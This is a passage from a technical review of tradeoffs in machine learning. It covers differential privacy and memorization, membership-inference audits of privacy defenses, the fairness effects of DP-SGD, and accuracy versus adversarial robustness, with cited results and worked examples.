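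Suppose that, on both databases, a method has a probability of at least p of publishing a figure less than half a point from the true value. No figure can be that close to both true values, so on the first database, the probability of publishing a figure that close to the second database's true value is at most 1 − p. On the second database, that probability can be at most 2.7 times as high, but it must also be at least p. So p ≤ 2.7(1 − p), and p is at most 73%. On at least one of the databases, any method therefore has more than a 25% chance of being off by half a point or more.

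With 100,000 patients, the same argument gives a minimum error of 0.005 points. This minimum shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data, faster than sampling error, so privacy need not noticeably harm simple statistics about large groups.

Rare cases are harder. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models data as a mixture of many small groups, such as one bird species photographed from one angle. Some groups will appear in the training data exactly once. The learning algorithm can't distinguish those common enough to turn up in future cases from those too rare to matter again, so the best strategy is to memorize the labels of all these single examples. Feldman defines memorization of an example as how much training on it raises the model's chance of predicting its label correctly.

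He proves that a model's expected error is at least

best possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples it gets wrong),

where τ is the average share of the population that a group makes up, given that it appeared once in the data. In a typical case with 50,000 groups, 50,000 examples and ten classes, about 17% of the examples are one-offs. A learner that refuses to memorize them has an error rate about 7 points above the best possible rate of 15%.

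Differential privacy restricts this kind of memorization. If the other examples leave ten labels equally likely, a private model can label a one-off example correctly with probability at most e^ε/10 + δ, which is about 27% at ε = 1 and 60% at ε = 1.8. For 5,000 groups and ε = 1.8, Feldman calculates that privacy adds at least 3.5 percentage points of error with 10,000 examples and at least 1.5 with 50,000. This minimum can be higher for parts of the population with fewer examples.

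When ε exceeds 2.3, the limit on accuracy for one-off examples passes 100%, so the theorem no longer implies any loss. It therefore can't explain the 14 points of accuracy that De and colleagues' network still lost on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Nobody has shown that this loss is unavoidable, and better methods may reduce it further.

The theorem also assumes that the rest of the data doesn't reveal a rare example's label, that group sizes follow a long-tailed distribution, and that learning one example helps with the rest of its group. Pretraining weakens the first assumption, because a network that already recognizes many birds may not need to memorize an unusual one. This may partly explain why pretraining helps private models so much.

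Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) prove in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that a learner may have to store much more than the label. Suppose the members of a group agree on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no features, and the other 900 are random. A learner can't tell from a single example which 100 matter. If it stores the whole record, a new member of the group will match it on about 550 features and an outsider on about 500, a difference of more than three standard deviations. If it stores only 100 features chosen at random, the expected matches are 55 and 50, a difference of about one standard deviation. The learner therefore has to keep nearly the whole record, including hundreds of irrelevant features, to recognize new members reliably.

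In Brown and colleagues' tasks, every nearly optimal learner must store a fixed fraction of the information in its training data, even though most of that information is useless for prediction. The proofs assume that the groups are independent and that the dataset is small enough for many groups to appear only once. They don't show whether a real attacker could extract the stored information, but in experiments on artificial data, simple attacks on trained models recovered on average over 97% of the features of examples that were the only ones from their group. Differential privacy limits how much a model can store about its data, so private learners may be less accurate on tasks like these. Brown and colleagues add that earlier work proved striking gaps between private and ordinary learning on other problems.

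A learner needs to memorize less when it sees more examples from each group. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) considers a learner that must distinguish members of a group from background data after seeing n members, each described by d numbers. When the group follows a bell-shaped distribution, the learner must memorize on the order of d/n bits about those members. In the task where some features are fixed and others are random, the number of bits falls much faster, in proportion to d/4ⁿ, because each new example reveals more of the features that don't matter. Simple algorithms nearly achieve both limits over the range of n that the theorems cover. Privacy and accuracy therefore conflict most for people who resemble nobody else in the data.

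### Defenses that seemed to cost nothing

Researchers usually test defenses that lack a formal guarantee with membership inference attacks. In the strongest common attack, the attacker trains dozens of "shadow" models, half with a target record and half without, and notes how confidently each model classifies that record. The attacker then checks which half the victim's model more closely resembles in its confidence on the record. The usual score is the share of training records the attack identifies while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of records outside the training set.

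Aerni and colleagues show the problem with averaging this score over a dataset by inventing an absurd defense called "name and shame", which publishes whether one particular person was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. That person has no privacy. But in a test on 50,000 records, the defense raises the attacker's average score by at most 0.002 percentage points, so it would pass as almost perfectly private.

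Real models show the same pattern in a milder form. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure how exposed each image was. The average score was 4%, but the attack identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images were mislabeled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land. Feldman argues that an accurate model has to memorize such cases.

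Training 20,000 models for every defense would be impractical. Aerni and colleagues instead planted 500 *canaries*, examples designed to be as exposed as the worst real ones, and trained 64 models per defense. Images with random wrong labels worked well on an undefended model. For the five defenses they studied, they adapted the canaries, the attack or both:

| Defense | How it tries to protect data | What exposed it |
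|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Randomizes the confidence scores that the model reports | An attack that uses only predicted labels, on 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image |
| RelaxLoss | Keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely | Mislabeled images |
| SELENA | Trains several models, then a final one on labels from models that never saw the image in question | Mislabeled images with a duplicate in the data |
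| Data-free distillation | Trains the final model only on synthetic images | Mislabeled images |
| Self-supervised learning | Learns most of its features without labels | Pictures from another dataset, with an attack on the model's internal features |

Against SELENA, the attack scored 13.8% with mislabeled images alone and 52.7% when duplicates were added, because a model that never saw a mislabeled image may still have seen its duplicate and can pass on the wrong label. Data-free distillation had looked like one of the safest defenses on average, but the attack scored 72.2% against it on canaries, the second-worst result of all. Depending on the defense, the average had understated leakage from the most exposed records by a factor of 2 to more than 50. Evaluations of adversarial robustness have also used attacks too weak to reveal a problem.

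Canaries measure the worst case, so these scores don't describe the risk to a typical record. The pictures from another dataset may also be more exposed than any real CIFAR-10 image, which would exaggerate the leakage from self-supervised learning. But a promise of privacy applies to each person in the data, so an average can't show whether a defense protects everyone.

Aerni and colleagues ran the same kind of test on DP-SGD, tuned to be about as accurate as the other defenses. At 88% accuracy, the most private of the five defenses leaked ten times as much as DP-SGD. At 91%, defenses of similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much. But DP-SGD's ε was above 3,000 in the first case and above 100 million in the second, too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee. The only evidence that it protects privacy at these settings is that known attacks fail, and a better attack could change the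 ranking.

SELENA and data-free distillation reached 92% to 93% accuracy, slightly higher than either DP-SGD model, but leaked far more. When Aerni and colleagues pushed DP-SGD to about 92%, it also stopped giving reasonable protection. They suggest that without public data, no defense may be able to protect the most exposed images at that accuracy, because classifying the rarest test images correctly may require memorizing similar training images.

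## Privacy and fairness: whether private training harms some groups more

Differential privacy may lower accuracy more for some groups than for others. If a small group loses the most, the private model is less fair than an ordinary one, at least when fairness means similar accuracy for every group. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about how often this happens and whether better training prevents it.

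### What clipping does to a small group

DP-SGD clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C and then adds noise. The gradient is usually long when the model is badly wrong about the example. Models tend to learn common patterns first, so gradients for examples from small or unusual groups stay long for more of the training, and clipping removes more of their signal.

Suppose a batch has ten examples and the network has two parameters. Nine examples come from a large group and have gradient (1, 0). The tenth comes from a small group that the model fits badly, and has gradient (0, 9). The average is (0.9, 0.9), so ordinary training changes both parameters equally. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of C = 1 cuts the tenth to (0, 1), and the average becomes (0.9, 0.1). The step shrinks from 1.27 to 0.91 and points almost entirely in the direction that helps the large group.

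Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, argue that clipping does most of its harm by changing the direction of training steps. A larger step size can compensate for steps that are only too short, but errors in direction accumulate over training. They tested this without added noise on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after cutting the digit 8 to about 1% of the training data. A network that took steps of the clipped length in the original direction recognized 93.5% of the 8s, compared with 84.1% for a network that took steps of the original length in the clipped direction. For the digit 2, which was not rare, the figures were 99.0% and 96.8%.

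Their remedy shrinks all gradients by the same factor, which preserves the direction. In the example above, dividing every gradient by nine gives an average of (0.1, 0.1). But that step is only 0.14 long and the noise stays the same size, so there is more than six times as much noise relative to signal as with ordinary clipping. Despite this drawback, the method (called DPSGD-Global-Adapt) beat DP-SGD for both groups in two image tests with the same ε:

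| Test and group | Ordinary training | DP-SGD | DPSGD-Global-Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit 2 | 98.0% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| MNIST, digit 8 (rare) | 84.3% | 26.3% | 65.5% |
| Celebrity photos without eyeglasses | 95.8% | 86.5% | 94.2% |
| Celebrity photos with eyeglasses (rare) | 89.7% | 74.0% | 84.5% |

Part of the unequal loss under DP-SGD was therefore an artifact of the training method.

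A group's size is one of several factors that affect how much private training harms it. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives an upper limit on each group's error and traces the differences between groups to three sources: the strength of the group's features, clipping, and the group's share of the data. Esipova and colleagues cite cases in which a larger group lost more accuracy because its gradients were longer.

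### The original finding

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, first reported that private training can harm some groups more than others. They kept only 500 of MNIST's 5,851 training images of the digit 8. A network trained without differential privacy recognized 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s, while one trained with DP-SGD at ε = 6.23 recognized 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s.

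Neither part of DP-SGD caused this drop alone. The network recognized 93% of the 8s with only clipping, and the same share with only noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that the long gradients of the 8s can compensate for the noise unless clipping shortens them. After 60 passes through the data with both, the average gradient for the 8s still had a length of 110, compared with 11 for the common digits. The network was still making large errors on the 8s, but its training steps were too small to correct them.

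Esipova and colleagues ran nearly the same test with a similar ε but different networks and settings. Accuracy on the 8s fell by 58 points in their experiment and by 20 in the original. The privacy guarantee and the size of the group therefore don't alone determine how much accuracy the group loses.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in more realistic tasks. Accuracy in classifying gender from photos dropped more for darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of 30,000 training images. Accuracy in judging whether tweets were positive or negative dropped more for African-American English, which had 1,000 tweets against 60,000 in standard English. The tweet result is hard to interpret because the private model couldn't learn the original task well, so the researchers added an emoji indicating sentiment and dialect to 90% of the tweets. The test therefore partly measured how well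 each model learned a rare emoji.

### Whether tuning removes the effect

Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues objected in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* (2023) that earlier studies had mostly run DP-SGD with settings that worked well for an ordinary model. They also criticized the use of artificially small groups, and of classes such as the digit 8 in place of groups of people.

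They trained networks on five tabular datasets, choosing the settings separately for ordinary and private training. They measured performance by AUC (called AUROC earlier). The gap, shown in parentheses below, is the difference between the highest and lowest AUC among groups defined by both race and sex. All figures are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Private, reused settings | Private, tuned settings |
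|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 90.6 (12.6) | 84.8 (22.3) | 90.1 (18.4) |
| Census income | 88.8 (25.5) | 81.6 (35.0) | 88.2 (22.3) |
| Census employment | 88.4 (34.0) | 81.1 (31.3) | 87.0 (20.7) |
| Law school (bar exam) | 83.4 (4.4) | 77.6 (4.2) | 79.6 (5.8) |
| COMPAS | 69.0 (11.6) | 53.5 (13.0) | 68.6 (8.2) |

Tuning recovered most of the lost performance. The tuned private models had smaller gaps than the ordinary ones on three of the five datasets, and smaller demographic parity gaps on all five. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues concluded that private training doesn't necessarily make a model less fair.

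The gaps are imprecise, however, because some groups are tiny. Adult's test data, for example, include only 60 American Indian women. The tuned private model's error-rate gap on that dataset was exactly 80 percentage points in all ten training runs, which suggests that a handful of people determined it.

Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, provided stronger evidence for the same conclusion. They pretrained a network on 14 million public images, then used DP-SGD to adapt it to chest X-rays. On 377,000 X-rays, the private version reached an AUC of 79.5% at ε = 8, compared with 81.1% for the ordinary version. They trained each version 20 times and compared the AUC of groups defined by age, sex and race with the AUC for all patients. The private models' gaps were no larger on average. The difference between private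 and ordinary models varied more in small groups, but in both directions.

Pretraining may explain part of this result, because a network that already has good visual features needs to learn less about each group from the private data. Berrada and colleagues also report the same finding for models trained from scratch on smaller datasets, but they warn that a group may need to be some minimum size before private training works as well for it as non-private training.

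Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, then tested the tuning claim more broadly. They used four tabular and two image datasets, with two groups in each and ε = 5. They tried 384 private settings on each of the three smaller tabular datasets and 150 on each of the others. The table shows whether private training with reused settings significantly widened the gap between groups, and whether tuning then helped:

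| Dataset | Accuracy gap | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Wider; tuning reduced it | Not significantly wider |
| Law school | Not significantly wider | Not significantly wider |
| COMPAS | Wider; tuning removed the increase | Wider; tuning removed the increase |
| Census employment | Not significantly wider | Wider; tuning didn't help |
| Celebrity photos | Wider; tuning didn't help | Wider; tuning reduced it |
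| MNIST, digits 2 and 8 | Wider; tuning didn't help | Wider; tuning didn't help |

Tuning improved overall performance on every dataset but removed the extra accuracy gap on only one of the four datasets where it had appeared. Demelius and colleagues still recommend tuning on private models. On several datasets, the more accurate settings also had smaller gaps, and models tuned this way had more predictable gaps than models with reused settings.

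They also reanalyzed the results of Santana de Oliveira and colleagues. With reused settings, private training significantly widened the AUC gap on only two of the five datasets, so tuning had less of an effect to remove than the conclusion implied. Tuning did not clearly improve results on one of those two datasets, Adult.

DPSGD-Global-Adapt did not reliably reduce the accuracy gap either. With both methods tuned, its gap was significantly smaller than DP-SGD's on two of the six datasets.

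The remaining gaps may still be avoidable. Demelius and colleagues tried only batches of 256 and 512 examples and didn't pretrain their networks. Berrada and colleagues list much larger batches as one of the most important improvements to private training, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov earlier found that larger batches narrowed the gap, though with a weaker privacy guarantee. The combination that worked on X-rays might also work on the celebrity photos.

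### Why accuracy and AUC disagree

In Demelius and colleagues' results on the Adult and census employment datasets, accuracy and AUC lead to different conclusions about whether private training harms some groups more. This can happen because accuracy depends on a cutoff, while AUC depends only on how the model ranks people.

Suppose a model gives the two qualified members of a small group scores of 70% and 60%, and the two unqualified members scores of 40% and 30%. With a cutoff of 50%, it classifies all four correctly. If private training lowers every score in the group by 25 points, the model rejects everyone and its accuracy for the group falls to 50%. The group's ranking is unchanged, so its AUC is still perfect. A study that measured only AUC would miss the harm to the two qualified people the model now rejects.

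The opposite can happen when one outcome is rare. If 10% of a group is qualified, a model that rejects everyone is 90% accurate. Private training could lower its AUC for the group from 90% to 50%, so that it ranks members no better than chance, without changing its accuracy.

Accuracy therefore better measures the effect of decisions at a fixed cutoff, while AUC better measures whether the model still has useful information about a group. If only the accuracy gap has widened, a separate cutoff for each group may recover the lost accuracy. In the example, a cutoff of 25% would restore every correct decision. Choosing that cutoff from private data uses some of the privacy budget. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) gives a private version of the method that uses group cutoffs to equalize error rates across groups.

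### The privacy lost to tuning

Tuning leaks information because the best-performing settings depend on the data. If two learning rates perform almost equally well, one person's record could determine which one the developer uses, and that choice would reveal something about the record.

Santana de Oliveira and colleagues counted this leakage for training runs with ε = 5 each. They divided the data into five parts and trained on four at a time, so each part was used four times, for a total of 20. They added 2 for searching over many settings and 5 for training the final model, which gives ε = 27. For membership inference, the limit on the ratio of correct to false accusations rises from about 150 at ε = 5 to more than 500 billion at ε = 27, which makes the formal guarantee almost meaningless. For a fair comparison, they also trained the model with reused settings once at the full ε = 27,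 and it still performed worse than the tuned model.

The true leakage is probably much smaller, since this calculation assumes the worst case at every stage. Demelius and colleagues cite attacks on tuned models that extracted hardly any extra information under practical conditions. They did not include tuning in their own ε of 5. Reusing an ordinary model's settings doesn't avoid this leakage, because someone chose them by training on the same data without privacy protection.

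Fairness methods can also increase leakage. *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Hongyan Chang and Reza Shokri in which enforcing fairness exposed more information about the disadvantaged group, probably because the model has to fit a small number of people more closely. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) notes that most research has examined only how privacy affects fairness. When a fairness method runs entirely inside differentially private training, ε still limits the leakage, so the conflict should result in lower accuracy or a larger gap between groups.

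### What theory rules out

Equal opportunity means that qualified people in every group are accepted at the same rate. *On the Compatibility of Privacy and Fairness* (Cummings et al., 2019) proved that a differentially private algorithm that always satisfies equal opportunity exactly can't be more accurate than a trivial rule.

The result follows from the limit that differential privacy puts on how much an output's probability can change between datasets. With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a dataset of 1,000 people, replacing one person's record can shrink the probability of an output by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. Replacing all 1,000 records can shrink it by a factor of at most e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴. Even that can't turn a positive probability into zero, so any model that the algorithm might produce from one dataset is also possible from every other dataset of the same size.

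If the algorithm always produces a fair model, each of these models must be fair on every possible dataset. But if a model accepts some kinds of people and rejects others, it will accept all the qualified members of one group and reject all the qualified members of the other in at least one dataset. So only a model that makes the same decision for everyone is fair on every dataset.

Agarwal (2020), in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, proves that the impossibility remains even if fairness need only be approximate, as long as the algorithm must *always* produce an approximately fair model. The 100-point gap in the dataset just described exceeds any useful tolerance. But an algorithm that produces an approximately fair model in all but one run in a million can still be accurate, because the proof relies on failures that may have a probability as low as 10⁻⁴³⁴. The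 theorem has almost no bearing on practical systems, which can't guarantee fairness with complete certainty anyway.

Equal opportunity can make a model useless even without privacy. In *On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity*, Pinzón and colleagues point out that this criterion is compatible with maximum accuracy when a person's features determine the outcome, but that the two are harder to reconcile when they don't. When the college in the earlier examples saw only an applicant's score, it could do no better than refuse everyone, even with no privacy requirement.

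*How Unfair Is Private Learning?* (Sanyal et al., 2022) proves more relevant limits concerning rare cases. These limits hold for any type of model and depend on the sizes and frequencies of the groups within a population. Feldman's theorem on one-off examples is a reason to expect this, since a group with many such examples may face a larger unavoidable loss.

For large datasets and simple models, Mangold and colleagues prove that privacy can't change fairness much. Their argument has two steps. If two models have similar parameters, they make different decisions only about people close to the cutoff. The noise that privacy requires also moves the parameters less as the dataset grows. Combining these gives

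change in a group's fairness ≤ K × χ × √p / (nε),

where p is the number of parameters, n is the number of training records, and K collects constants and terms that vary slowly. χ is larger for groups with many members near the cutoff, so these groups may be affected more. Doubling the data roughly halves the limit.

They calculated the limit for logistic regression at ε = 1, measuring how far each group's error rates differ from those of the whole population. With 182,000 celebrity photos, privacy could change the average difference by at most 9.8 points. With 1.5 million census records, the limit was 0.26 points. The changes they observed were smaller than these limits. The limit applies in both directions, so privacy can't make such a model much fairer either. It doesn't cover neural networks, because nobody has a good general limit on how far private training moves their parameters. It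 also covers only the difference between the private model and the ordinary one, which may itself be very unfair.

### Comparison with a trivial rule

A model that makes the same decision about everyone has no demographic parity gap and no error-rate gap. Private training can push a model toward doing this, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement. With reused settings, the private COMPAS model that Demelius and colleagues chose for its accuracy predicted only the negative outcome. Its accuracy gap was wider than the ordinary model's, but its parity gap was not.

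The same kind of rule is useful for checking reported tradeoffs. In *FAIRPLAI*, Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained standard models on five datasets with and without joint fairness and privacy requirements. On the Adult dataset, accuracy fell from 80% to 51%, which they present as the effect of enforcing both requirements.

In the Adult data described earlier, about 24% of people earn over $50,000, so a rule that always predicts "no" is about 76% accurate. It treats men and women identically. The rule reveals nothing about the data if the developer chooses it in advance, and very little if the developer uses a noisy count to learn which outcome is more common. At ε = 0.01, the noise in that count would typically be about 100, while about 25,000 more people fall below the income threshold than above it.

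On data with the original class shares, the constant rule would satisfy the fairness and privacy requirements and be 25 points more accurate than the fair and private model, so at least 25 of the 29 points lost would be an artifact. The constant rule is still useless for finding high earners, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of what the fair and private model can do.

Sanchez and colleagues don't mention rebalancing the classes. If they used equal numbers of high and low earners, a rule that makes the same prediction for everyone would be 50% accurate, and the comparison with it would no longer prove that the loss is an artifact. But an accuracy of 51% would then mean the fair and private model had learned almost nothing.

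Another table in the paper also suggests that the 29-point loss is avoidable. It lists a model for Adult with 82% accuracy at ε = 1 and a disparity of 4 points, which is more accurate than the 80% baseline without either requirement. The paper doesn't reconcile this with the 51% accuracy. On COMPAS, its private models score between 81% and 86%, while its ordinary baseline scores 76%. These comparisons evidently don't all use the same models or data, so the differences between scores don't measure the effect of privacy or fairness.

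## Accuracy and adversarial robustness

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary neural network classifies about 95% of unaltered test images correctly. If an attacker can shift every pixel by up to 3% of its range, accuracy falls to nearly zero. In 2018 the leading defense, adversarial training, raised accuracy on attacked images (*robust accuracy*) to about 45% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images (*clean accuracy*) to 87%. Researchers disagree about whether the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable or comes from too little data and imperfect training.

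### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training reduces a network's average loss, L, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

Here f is the network with parameters θ, x is an image with label y, and S is the set of allowed changes δ to the image. On CIFAR-10, S usually contains every change that alters each pixel by at most 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1.

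The inner search starts from a random change to the image and computes how each pixel affects the loss. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit. After about ten steps, the outer part updates the parameters as in ordinary training, but on the altered image. The repeated search makes training take several times as much computation.

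### A population where the conflict is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a population in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each case has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. Each case also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label.

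Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move each feature by 0.06 can make that sign wrong 99.9% of the time. But 0.06 is far too little to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

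Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most 19e on this population. In 100 typical cases, the strong feature is wrong in five, where it contradicts the weak features. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can make only one error, so it must follow the weak features in at least four of those five cases. The attack then makes the weak features point to the wrong class in every case. In 95 cases the strong feature is still right, so the features conflict as before and the classifier again follows the weak ones at least four times in five, making at least 76 errors. In the other five cases, every feature points to the wrong class. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%.

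More data can't remove the tradeoff, since the proof applies even to classifiers built with perfect knowledge of the population. But lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 95% raises the best possible robust accuracy from 19% to 95%, while the CIFAR-10 networks of 2018 lost about twice as much clean accuracy and gained less robust accuracy.

### Whether real classes are separated

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real images don't resemble this population. They call data *r-separated* if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, where the distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel. They measured these distances in four datasets:

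| Dataset | Closest training images from different classes | Closest test and training images from different classes | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than twice the attack size, once a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels are set aside.

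Yang and colleagues then prove that if a population is r-separated, some classifier labels every example correctly, even after any change smaller than r. The classifier assigns an image to the class that has the nearest member. A changed image is less than r from its original, so it is less than r from its own class and more than 2r − r = r from every other class. With the CIFAR-10 figures, an attacked training image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other. They conclude that the tradeoff is not intrinsic to image classification. They note that the population of Tsipras and colleagues isn't separated, because bell curves have endless tails that overlap.

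The measured distances are weaker evidence than this suggests. The theorem applies only if the whole population is separated, and a finite sample can look separated when the population is not. For example, a sample from Tsipras and colleagues' population would pass the test easily, even though the conflict between accuracy and robustness in that population is unavoidable. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 cases, any two cases with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 on at least one feature, which is over 60 times the attack size of 0.06. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect results on the whole distribution, but they still expect high accuracy and robustness to be possible on these test sets.

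Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, give a different argument for the same conclusion. Researchers choose attacks too small for people to notice, so a person is an accurate and robust classifier. This argument is more persuasive than the one based on distances, as long as people do classify the attacked images correctly.

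### Why a classifier that exists may be out of reach

Even if the classes are separated, the nearest-member rule requires a list of every possible cat and every possible dog. A learner has only its training images, and a new cat may be closer to one of the training dogs than to any of the training cats.

Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, study cases where a straight boundary separates the classes with just enough room for the attack. With n examples, a standard method has a clean error rate of order 1/n. But for every learning method, there is a population of this kind on which the robust error rate is at least of order d/n, where d is the number of features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features (32 × 32 pixels in three colors). If the classes are further apart than the attack requires, the dependence on d disappears.

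*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found a similar gap with a simpler population. Two classes have opposite centers, about one unit from zero on each of d features. The noise on each feature is of order d^(1/4), so it can be larger than the signal. One labeled example is still enough for 99% clean accuracy if the classifier uses that example's features as weights. These weights are very noisy, but their errors are random and mostly cancel when the classifier adds up the weighted features of a new case.

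An attacker prevents the cancellation by pushing each feature against its weight, so the errors in the weights add up. Averaging n examples shrinks these errors by a factor of √n. For an attack of size ε, a constant multiple of ε²√d examples is enough for 99% robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no algorithm does much better than giving every case the same answer if the number of examples is smaller than this by a factor of about log d. High clean and robust accuracy are compatible on this population, but a classifier trained on too few examples will still be vulnerable to attack.

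The size of the gap depends on the data. In a second population, features are either +1 or −1, and a classifier can first round each attacked feature to the nearer value, so one training example is again enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which helps explain why robustness was so much easier to achieve on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

### How robust training can lower clean accuracy

A shortage of data explains low robust accuracy, but it does not yet explain why clean accuracy falls. Attacked training images have correct labels, and more correctly labeled data should improve clean accuracy.

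Raghunathan and colleagues show that adding correct training examples can increase a model's error. Suppose an outcome always equals a case's first feature, and the second feature is irrelevant. The model uses the smallest weights that fit the training data. The data so far contain no information about either feature, so both weights are zero. Then a correct example is added in which both features and the outcome are 1, and both weights become ½. This moves the first weight halfway to its correct value of 1, but moves the second away from its correct value of 0. If the second feature has more than three times the variance of the first in future cases, the expected squared error goes up. Enough further examples would correct both weights.

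*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same team, has an example closer to adversarial training. The true function is a staircase, flat around each whole number, but nearly all the data lie exactly on whole numbers, where a straight line fits perfectly. Ordinary training finds the line. Robust training requires the same output around each data point, so it has to learn the steps, and with 40 examples its predictions are poor where it has no data. With 25,000 examples it does better than ordinary training. Poor optimization can't explain the result with 40 examples, because the problem is convex, meaning that training can't get stuck on a poor solution.

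CIFAR-10 networks show the same signs. In that paper's figures, an adversarially trained network classified 100% of attacked training images correctly but only 45.8% of attacked test images. The network was therefore flexible enough to fit the attacked training images, but it failed to generalize to new ones. The loss of clean accuracy also shrank as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues extrapolate that the loss would disappear with enough data, which is plausible but goes beyond what they measured.

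Tsipras and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite trend. In their experiments, adversarial training helped clean accuracy when data were scarce, particularly on MNIST, and hurt it on the full datasets. Part of the disagreement was an artifact. On MNIST, the 2019 paper also found that adversarial training helped most when data were scarce, but with more data it reached the same small error as standard training. The paper attributes this difference to a different starting point for the network's parameters, which made the training work better. A theoretical study by Min and colleagues, which the 2020 paper cites, also allows for both trends. It found that the loss of accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing if attacks are weak, but never disappears if they are strong enough to change the correct answer.

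### More images and better training

If data are the bottleneck, unlabeled images should help, because an ordinary network can label them fairly accurately. *Robust self-training* first trains an ordinary network on the labeled images, uses it to label the others, and then applies adversarial training to both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabeled data, this method never has a larger clean error than ordinary training. They then tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabeled images:

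| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabeled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabeled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images improved both scores of the adversarially trained network. They also helped the ordinary network, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows, where adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 4.6 points. Without the extra images, the loss was 7.9 points, so more data removed about two fifths of the measured tradeoff.

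The conflict also depends on the kind of attack. When the attacker could rotate and shift images instead of altering pixels, training on the worst of ten random versions of each image raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9% and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%.

Yang and colleagues improved generalization without extra data. They used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and added *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Dropout was already a standard technique, so part of the earlier accuracy loss was an artifact of training. Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10, where adding it to plain adversarial training raised clean accuracy but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

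Later researchers replaced unlabeled photos with images from generative models. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests CIFAR-10 models with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack, and lists a lower score if a stronger attack is known:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (2018) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| With unlabeled images (2019) | 89.7% | 59.5% |
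| With 50 million generated images (2023) | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| With 300 million generated images (2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Robust and ordinary networks combined (2024) | 95.2% | 69.7% |

Between 2018 and 2024, robust accuracy rose by 30 points, while the loss of clean accuracy relative to the ordinary model in the first row fell from nearly eight points to about one. The last model scores higher than that ordinary model on both measures. Most of the tradeoff measured in 2018 was therefore not imposed by the population the data were drawn from.

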